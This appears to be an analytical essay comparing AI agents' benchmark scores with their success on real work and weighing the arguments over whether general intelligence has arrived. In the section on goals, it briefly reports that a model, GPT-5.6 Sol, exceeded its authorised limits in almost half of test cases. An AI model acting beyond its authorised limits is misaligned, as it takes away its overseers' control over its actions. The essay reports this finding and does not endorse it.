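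The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues published in October 2025, tests AI agents on 240 complete freelance projects, such as product animations, architectural plans and small video games. The projects took freelancers 29 hours on average. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would consider its work at least as good as the freelancer's and accept it. The best agent at launch, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, and Claude Opus 4.5 later succeeded on 3.75%.

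Much of the difference between the two tests' results probably comes from the kind of work. Many GDPval tasks end in a document, a spreadsheet or slides, while many of the freelance projects need 3D models, video or sound, which language models are worse at producing and checking. The freelance projects are also longer, and a client needs every part to work. If a project has ten parts and an agent does each one acceptably 70% of the time, all ten will be acceptable only 3% of the time. In GDPval, by contrast, a model can win with a flawed report if the human expert's report is worse.

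GDPval tasks also include much of the context that the request about March lacked. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models do better when given more context, so the models would presumably do worse if they had to find it themselves. All the scores above predate Astra, and the gap between the two tests may be quite different now.

### OpenAI's records of its own research

In September 2026 OpenAI published data on how often coding agents succeeded at tasks its researchers gave them during their daily work, rather than at tasks designed as tests. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and left out those with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group had needed at least one human intervention.

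In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition includes no required success rate and no limit on how much direction the intern may need.

The November update estimates how often agents succeed without any human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes that OpenAI had updated its method, so the new figures don't simply continue the September ones:

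| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. OpenAI highlights three kinds, and more appear in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) and in a Russian article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some of the categories may overlap:

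| Kind of work | Success without human help |
| --- | --- |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

The 25% is surprising given that models score above 80% on programming benchmarks. But code for serving models has to fit into a large system that the company keeps changing, and its faults may appear only under heavy use. That makes it more like the question about March than a typical benchmark task.

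### Whether the real horizon is sixteen minutes

Google published a similar chart, for a single period, when it released Gemini 4 Argon. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses both companies' data to estimate that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. He also estimates this 80% horizon from benchmark scores, using the rule of thumb that it doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The benchmark-based estimates are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as the estimates from company data.

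OpenAI's two time bands are enough for a rough check. Treat the tasks in each band as if they took 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints, and fit METR's logistic curve to the success rates:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The last figure matches Naam's, though partly by luck. He adjusted the data first, and the 80% horizons here come from extending the curve to tasks far shorter than two hours. The table also fits his finding that the 80% horizon at OpenAI has grown much more slowly than benchmark-based forecasts predicted. But the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, or a doubling every five months, which is close to the 4.7-month doubling time from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 on METR's tests.

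The two horizons can grow at such different rates if some tasks fail however short they are. A researcher may ask for something impossible, or so vaguely that no one could tell what she wants, or one of the agent's tools may break. Suppose this happens with 15% of requests. To succeed on 80% of all requests, the agent then has to succeed on 94% of the others. For a model that has an 8-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 on sound requests, the measured horizons would be:

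| | All requests sound | 15% of requests hopeless |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% horizon | 8 hours | 5.3 hours |
| 80% horizon | 1.6 hours | 20 minutes |

Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for tool errors, and he reports that the uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions much. But an 80% horizon is very sensitive to the share of hopeless requests, which he has to estimate. If 20% of requests were hopeless, the model would have no 80% horizon at all. Whether to excuse failures on vague requests is also debatable. A good colleague would ask what the researcher meant, so a wrong guess should count partly as the agent's failure.

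The task lengths aren't equivalent either. METR measures how long generally skilled programmers take, and Naam acknowledges that a specialist might need as little as a tenth of that time. OpenAI's researchers are specialists in their own code. If OpenAI's lengths are estimates of how long its own researchers would take, a 16-minute task there could be a 160-minute task on METR's scale. The gap would then shrink from 33-fold to about threefold. The nine-hour figure being compared with the 16 minutes is also a projection. The METR chart that Naam reproduces goes up to only four hours at 80% success, for Claude Mythos Preview.

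Naam's criticism of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI progress becomes explosive, holds up better. He finds that the scenario's original version overestimates the length of real tasks more than a hundredfold. Allowing a factor of ten for expertise would still leave an overestimate of more than tenfold.

Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents, and OpenAI warns that changes in these choices may explain part of the improvement since March. If researchers gave agents equal amounts of monitoring and serving code, the success rate would be 52%. If they raised the share of monitoring code to three quarters, the rate would rise to 65.5% with no change in the agents' ability. The bias can also go the other way, because researchers may give better agents harder work. OpenAI's September post reports that researchers were handing over more long and high-level tasks, although high-level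 planning still made up a minimal share of the agents' output.

Google's own examples sound far more impressive than the nine-minute figure. According to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained*, Argon agents are helping to move codebases of more than 800,000 lines from C and C++ to the programming language Rust. The model also scored 77.9% on DeepSWE v1.1, a benchmark of long software tasks. Argon could still have a low success rate on everyday requests. Google chose the examples, and moving a program to another language has an unusually clear goal, because the new version has to behave like the old one.

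For these reasons, METR's hours can't be converted into working hours with any confidence. But OpenAI's data do support the simpler claim that in October, agents did not usually finish two to eight hours' worth of work without help from the researcher who assigned it.

An agent like this can still be useful if its work is quick to check. Suppose a researcher gives it a three-hour task that it has a 46% chance of completing, and does the task herself if it fails. If she can check the result in 20 minutes, she saves about an hour on average. If checking takes an hour and a half, she loses a few minutes. TechRadar reports that seemingly finished work sometimes needed substantial correction, which makes checking slow.

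OpenAI's researchers evidently find the agents worth using. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents per day in October. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 said they would rather have the latest internal model than a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). Low success rates are therefore compatible with METR's finding that AI has sped up Anthropic's research. Naam instead cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. They leave open how much came from AI.

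### From more code to more software

Users' opinions of AI tools are weak evidence of whether the tools save time, as METR found in a 2025 trial. It recruited 16 experienced developers, who listed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced it by 20%.

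METR's follow-up, with tools from late 2025, suggested instead that AI saved time. Developers who had been in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less. METR considered these estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and kept some tasks out of the study to avoid doing so. AI probably helps most on those tasks, which would make the real saving larger than estimated.

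Neither trial shows whether the time saved leads to more software that people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, without a corresponding increase in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

Releases can increase less than code output even if the additional code is good. If coding is 36% of the work behind a release, and it becomes 2.8 times as fast while the rest takes as long as before, the number of releases rises by 30%. The rest of the work includes deciding what to build, reviewing the code and finding out why it fails on a customer's machine. Better models might speed up these steps too. Downloads also depend on how many new programs people want, which may not change however good the models get.

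In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 work on unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the resulting papers. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and the original authors may favour their own approach, but the result fits METR's finding that models are weaker on tasks that need judgment.

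OpenAI's researchers describe the same weakness, though it may be shrinking. Infobae reports that they credited people with every central idea they named behind GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra was released in November, and the researchers who worked on its pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said that his main idea started working well only after Codex suggested a change. Another had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

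### Limits of ability and slow adoption

AI may also add little to a company's output because few people there use it. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly everyone at OpenAI uses Codex, while use elsewhere is lower and more uneven. Slow adoption is therefore a poor explanation for the failures in OpenAI's own data, though a much better one for failures at a company whose accountants have never tried an agent.

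To separate the two causes, one has to know both how much work people hand over and how much of it the agents complete. Here are two imaginary companies with the same result:

| | Share of tasks handed over | Success rate | Share of all tasks completed by agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company A | 80% | 40% | 32% |
| Company B | 40% | 80% | 32% |

Company A needs better agents, while Company B might get more work from the agents it already has. The exception is if Company B's staff have correctly guessed that agents would fail at the remaining 60%.

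OpenAI's and Anthropic's published figures measure different parts of this table, and neither can be used to check the other. OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on tasks that researchers handed over. Anthropic's figure, that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, is closer to the last column. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and that Anthropic weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

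Usage data alone can't show whether benchmark gains carry over to real work either. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of individual Codex users who submitted at least one task estimated to take a human more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. This shows that people are willing to try agents on longer work, but not how often the agents finish it.

Some failures don't clearly belong to either cause. If the office assistant can't explain the March figures because nobody gave it access to the supplier's emails, its employer can fix that in an afternoon. If only two colleagues know the explanation, the assistant has to work out whom to ask and remember the answer when the April figures look wrong too.

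## The argument over whether general intelligence has arrived

Seven months before Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, four academics had already argued the same in *Nature*. The philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the machine-learning researcher Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* in February 2026. Unlike Brockman and Huang, they explained what they meant by general intelligence and what evidence they relied on. Erika Johnson summarises their argument for the University of California, and Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on a philosophy blog, quotes its main passages. In numbered steps, it runs roughly as follows:

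1. Individual people have general intelligence. It consists of breadth, meaning ability in many domains such as mathematics, language, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth, meaning strong performance within those domains.
2. It does not require perfection, mastery of every field, a human kind of mind or superhuman ability. It also does not require a body, goals of one's own or fast learning.
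3. We credit other people with general intelligence because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. The same kind of evidence should count for machines.
4. Current language models can pass as human in conversation and solve expert-level problems in several domains.
5. Current language models therefore have general intelligence, insofar as individual people do.

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence for step 4 into three tiers. The lowest is ordinary conversation, where they point to a 2025 experiment in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time. The middle tier includes gold-medal results at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which they don't require because hardly anyone achieves it.

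In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus dispute the definition, the reliance on outward behaviour and the evidence from tests. Their essay expands a reply they published in *Nature*.

### What the term used to mean

Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that AGI originally meant flexible competence across a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones. They argue that Chen and colleagues weakened this definition to broad success on tests, and they cite Legg and Hutter, Goertzel, and Hendrycks and colleagues in support.

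But the term "AGI" never had one stable meaning. According to Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, AI systems met some older definitions years ago and still fall short of others. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google tells Musser that AGI arrived when models gained language, because people could then ask them for an open-ended range of things. He considers the first large language models general, though barely articulate, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. He and Peter Norvig made this case in 2023, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) credits Bubeck and colleagues with a similar claim about GPT-4. Legg and Hutter's formula measures degrees of intelligence and has no threshold for AGI that anyone could have lowered.

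Chen and colleagues' own argument contains a more awkward shift. They start from a common informal definition, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". Daniel Story, in a comment on Daily Nous, points out that they later reject the demand for a body as biased towards humans, although their starting definition is also about humans. The definition also fits poorly with breadth and depth. Almost any adult can remember tomorrow what a colleague said today, and Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 no points for this. That gap may not matter at all under breadth and depth, but whether it matters under the informal definition depends on how many exceptions "almost" allows.

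Chen and colleagues in turn accuse their critics of moving the goalposts by demanding a reliability or originality that no individual person has. The charge is fair against critics who demand a scientific revolution, but less fair against those who want a machine to act in the physical world, because that demand is old. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* recalls that in 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics".

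### What general intelligence can do without

Few people would insist that general intelligence be perfect, and Chen and colleagues are right that a person can have false memories and still be intelligent. The other exclusions in step 2 are harder to accept as they stand.

They argue that intelligence doesn't require a body, since people would call an alien intelligent even if it only communicated by radio. Will Conner, also commenting on Daily Nous, replies that people who think a body matters usually care about feedback, meaning an intelligent system has to act, see what happens and adjust. Later models partly meet this objection. Astra had to do this in ARC-AGI-3's games, though in a far simpler world than a kitchen.

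Chen and colleagues compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when someone asked. Conner thinks a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals when its situation changes. Agents now choose many intermediate goals for themselves, including unwelcome ones. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authorised limits in almost half of test cases, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. But someone had given Sol the task, so this result only partly answers Conner.

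The deepest disagreement is over whether general intelligence requires efficient learning. Chen and colleagues argue that a chess master who needed ten years to reach her level plays just as well as one who needed one. That is true of chess, but generality concerns how she does when she takes up something else. If she needs ten years for every new game, the faster learner is more intelligent by Chollet's definition, and most people would agree. Joscha Bach, an AGI researcher whom Musser interviewed, says that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than a person and would learn and reason much better.

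Astra still uses far more resources than a human brain. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity to power a brain through one of its games would cost 0.067 cents, while Astra's cheapest run cost about $315 per game. Astra's price also covers chips and profit, so the energy ratio is smaller than these figures suggest. No measurement can settle whether using more resources makes a system less intelligent or only more expensive, because that depends on how intelligence is defined.

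*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that AGI is impossible because building it would require modelling systems that mathematics can't adequately model. This conflicts with the claim that general intelligence doesn't need a human kind of mind, because if a very different design can produce it, developers don't have to model a human mind.

### Whether behaviour is enough

Quattrociocchi and colleagues object to step 3 because very different processes can produce the same output. In 1964 the psychologists Herrnstein and Loveland reported training pigeons to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without. The birds could also sort photographs they had never seen, but this doesn't imply that they could reason about people. In a more recent study, language models and human evaluators rated the reliability of news sources, and their final ratings often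 agreed. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, the people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models still gave confident ratings.

The news study is a good reason to distrust the final ratings, but it doesn't show that judging models by their behaviour is a mistake. The difference appeared in the models' behaviour once the researchers also examined confidence. It may also be shrinking. Live Science reports that Astra's hallucination rate was 4.2% in OpenAI's internal tests, compared with 12.2% for Sol, and that it fell from 92% to 51% in tests by Artificial Analysis. The two tests measure quite different things, and a rate of 51% is still bad.

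The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a more purely conceptual version of the objection on Daily Nous. A large enough look-up table could contain a good reply to every possible conversation, and nobody would call the table intelligent. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a table covering every text of 100 tokens would need about 10^470 entries, far more than the number of atoms in the visible universe. Maudlin accepts that nobody could build it, but argues that producing the right output is still conceptually different from being intelligent.

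Chen and colleagues can accept this because they treat behaviour as evidence of intelligence, not as its definition. No table could be large enough to hold every answer, so a system that handles unforeseen questions well must be doing something more efficient than looking up answers.

Maudlin's other argument, which is harder to answer, is that how much a piece of behaviour proves depends on what else we know about whoever produced it. A shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but not if she knows that the shop also sells convincing imitations. Similarly, passing the medical licensing exam is weaker evidence about a model than about a person. Asking for more evidence from a machine is therefore not necessarily a double standard. But testers can often get that evidence by directly checking what they would take for granted in a person, such as whether a model that explains a treatment well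 can also get the relevant facts from a confused patient.

Sometimes observers can also see part of the process. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model's symbolic notes in ARC-AGI-3 "extraordinarily vindicating" because he had argued for years that AI needs symbolic models of the world. He added that nobody outside OpenAI knows much about how the system works or how robust this ability is.

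### Whether the tests contained anything new

Critics of step 4 object that benchmarks measure narrow abilities under controlled conditions, and that developers train for them. Quattrociocchi and colleagues mention Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that reportedly passed a Turing test by exploiting superficial cues and gullible judges. GPT-4.5's result has a related weakness. Judges took it for a human much more often than they did the actual humans, so they can't have been very good at recognizing humans. The critics also cite a 2025 medical study in which models stayed accurate even when key information was missing from the question, yet became unstable after minor changes.

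This objection was strong in February, but later results have weakened it considerably. In April, when the best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, Chollet said that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Five months later, Astra scored far higher in both harnesses.

The open mathematical problems that models have solved are even better evidence. Zvi reports in *AI #189* that OpenAI's October release solved 90 of the top 500 open problems, with an average compute budget of three hours per question. He says in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge have since proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Teaching to the test can't explain these results, but they all come from fields with fixed rules and a definite way to check success.

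The critics also cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. Even if he is right, this is weak evidence about intelligence, because people were generally intelligent for thousands of years while productivity hardly grew.

Other results still support the novelty objection. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) concluded in July that AI struggles to learn from experience, based on EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether models improve with repeated attempts. That result predates Astra and may be out of date. However, Live Science reports that Astra only matched Sol on Artificial Analysis's general index and did worse on customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. METR's tasks that need judgment and OpenAI's records of its own research also support the objection, since models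 do worst when the problem is not clearly specified.

A better test of novelty would let a judge invent the tasks. *How to test for artificial general intelligence* proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" in which the judge can design any experience and doesn't reveal it in advance to the AI or to the human it is compared with. Developers couldn't train for specific tasks, but a reliable score would require many judges.

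### Astra and the tests proposed since Turing

A week after Astra's release, the AGI Society compared the model's published results with the tests that researchers have proposed since Turing's imitation game of 1950. The tests reflect different ideas of AGI. The Lovelace test requires a machine to create something that its designers can't explain from its design. In the coffee test, often attributed to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine must enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed testing machines on the jobs people do for pay. The comparison also covers game learning, robotics, self-driving cars and automated science.

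The AGI Society lists only evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and the Lovelace test. It says that Astra has not been directly evaluated on some other proposed dimensions of general intelligence either. Astra's available scores are uneven. It solved nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4 but only 59.3% of Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, and 41.4% of AutomationBench, a set of business workflows that span several applications.

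The comparison also shows why combining the achievements of different systems can mislead. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra had produced the proof, and Astra had formalised and checked it. The proof is therefore evidence of what OpenAI can build, but it does not show that Astra could have found it.

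In ACS's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh says the "general" in AGI "probably means there will never be a single test" for it.

### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* describes a December 2024 bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage bet that AI systems would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. If he is right, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity, and if not, Brundage will give $20,000. Both agree that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality.

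They describe four of the tasks as within reach of ordinary adults, two as expert work and four as the limit of human ability. They don't label each task, so the levels here follow the order of their list:

| Task | Level |
| --- | --- |
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and explain the plot and characters | Ordinary adult |
| Answer similar questions about a new novel, reading between the lines | Ordinary adult |
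| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts | Ordinary adult |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adult |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Expert |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description | Expert |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction | Limit of human ability |
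| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Limit of human ability |
| Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | Limit of human ability |
| Translate arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a program can verify | Limit of human ability |

A panel of judges will decide the bet. Developers may adapt a system to a task using around $1 million in compute and ten person-weeks of work, but ten completely separate systems wouldn't count. The bet excludes physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen.

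On the day of Astra's release, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten. 0dev's *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*, a news digest, reports second-hand that he credited Astra with one or two, without naming them. Both counts are far below eight, and both are the opinion of Marcus, one of the bettors, not a ruling by the judges.

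The strongest candidates are probably the video games and the proofs. Astra learned ARC-AGI-3's games quickly, but "almost any new video game" includes many with fast action and three-dimensional worlds. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis exists in Lean, and Claude has helped cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Zvi. The bet requires a system to translate the proofs in 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

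The proof doesn't seem to count as a success at Nobel-calibre discovery, because the task allows little or no human involvement and Alpoge was one of the two provers. Zvi's *AI #191* cites a survey in which 58% of Anthropic's staff expected Claude to make a Nobel-worthy discovery by 2027, so even there many had doubts. The books and screenplays look further off, since Zvi, who follows new models closely and is generally impressed by them, still calls AI systems "remarkably bad" at writing.

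For some of the other tasks, the difficulty is reliability. If a model writes legal briefs that cite 30 cases each, and it has a 1% chance of inventing each case, about 26% of the briefs will contain at least one invented case.

Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts by helping to develop the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues and then switching to the ten tasks in the bet, several of which look more like superintelligence. The bet is older than the definition, so the dates don't support the accusation of switching. But the complaint about difficulty is justified. A system that did everything on the list expected of ordinary adults and experts would complete only six tasks. To pass, it would need two more at the limit of human ability, and hardly anyone alive could meet that standard. Completing eight tasks would therefore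 be strong evidence of general intelligence, but a system that completed only six could still have it.

### A verdict for each definition

The answer to whether AGI has arrived varies with the definition, and so does the quality of the evidence behind it:

| Definition | What it requires | Best evidence | Verdict | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help | Not met | Judgment |
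| Huang's, from March 2026 | The ability to create a company worth $1 billion | No known case | Not measured | None |
| Morris's Emerging AGI | A general system at least equal to unskilled people | High scores in many fields | Met | Judgment |
| Morris's Competent AGI | A general system at least equal to the median skilled adult | Good results against professionals on GDPval's office tasks | Not measured across the full range | None |
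| Hendrycks's ten abilities | 100% across all ten | 57% for GPT-5, with zero for storing memories | Not met by GPT-5, not measured for Astra | Measurement |
| Burnell's ten faculties | A profile compared with a broad sample of adults | Hypothetical profiles only | Not measured | None |
| Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence | High reward across all computable environments, with no threshold for AGI | Nobody can compute it exactly | Not measured | None |
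| ARC Prize's, based on Chollet's | Learning any skill a person can, as efficiently | Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of ARC-AGI-3's levels | Not measured beyond such games | None |
| Wang's adaptation | Adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources | Mixed results on learning from experience | Not measured | None |
| Chen's breadth and depth | Strong performance in many domains, as in individual people | Conversation, olympiads and expert problems | Met | Judgment |
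| The ten-task bet | Eight of ten tasks | None or perhaps two | Not met | Judgment |

Only the verdict on GPT-5 comes from scoring a model with the definition's own method, and even that verdict depends on how Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the abilities. People still judge newer models by the same standard. The economist Basil Halperin says that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI" as measured against a well-educated adult (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). He tested GPT-5.6 by having it move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. One task with an older model is weak evidence, though a competent assistant could do that kind of task unsupervised.

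The verdict on OpenAI's charter is a judgment, because the 46% covers one company's research tasks and nobody has defined "most" work. It isn't very controversial, though. In November, Zvi wrote in *AI #195* that AI systems capable of all remote work might or might not arrive within a year, which implies that they hadn't arrived yet.

Halperin suggests looking at real interest rates (rates after inflation), because investors who expect much faster growth should demand higher ones. His rule of thumb is that real rates rise about one percentage point for each extra point of expected growth. They have risen by three or four points since 2021, and he attributes part of this to spending on data centres. But he also cites a finding that long-term Treasury yields fell slightly, on average, around major model releases, which may mean investors had hoped for more. Interest rates reflect how much investors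 expect AI to add to growth, but by Chen and colleagues' definition, a generally intelligent model could add almost nothing.

Huang's definition should be the easiest to check. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March that AGI had arrived, by which he meant an agent that creates a viral app worth a billion dollars before it "kind of dies away". He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Roytburg notes that Huang's September post didn't repeat the definition, and quotes the analyst Gil Luria, who calls the question hypothetical until one person with a model, or an agent alone, builds such a business. Even then, a billion-dollar valuation could be due as much to excited investors as to the agent.

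Testers could narrow several of the gaps in the table with little effort. Hendrycks and colleagues' memory questions, for example, take minutes to ask. A tester could tell Astra something on Monday and ask about it on Tuesday, once with a notes file and once without, and publish both results.
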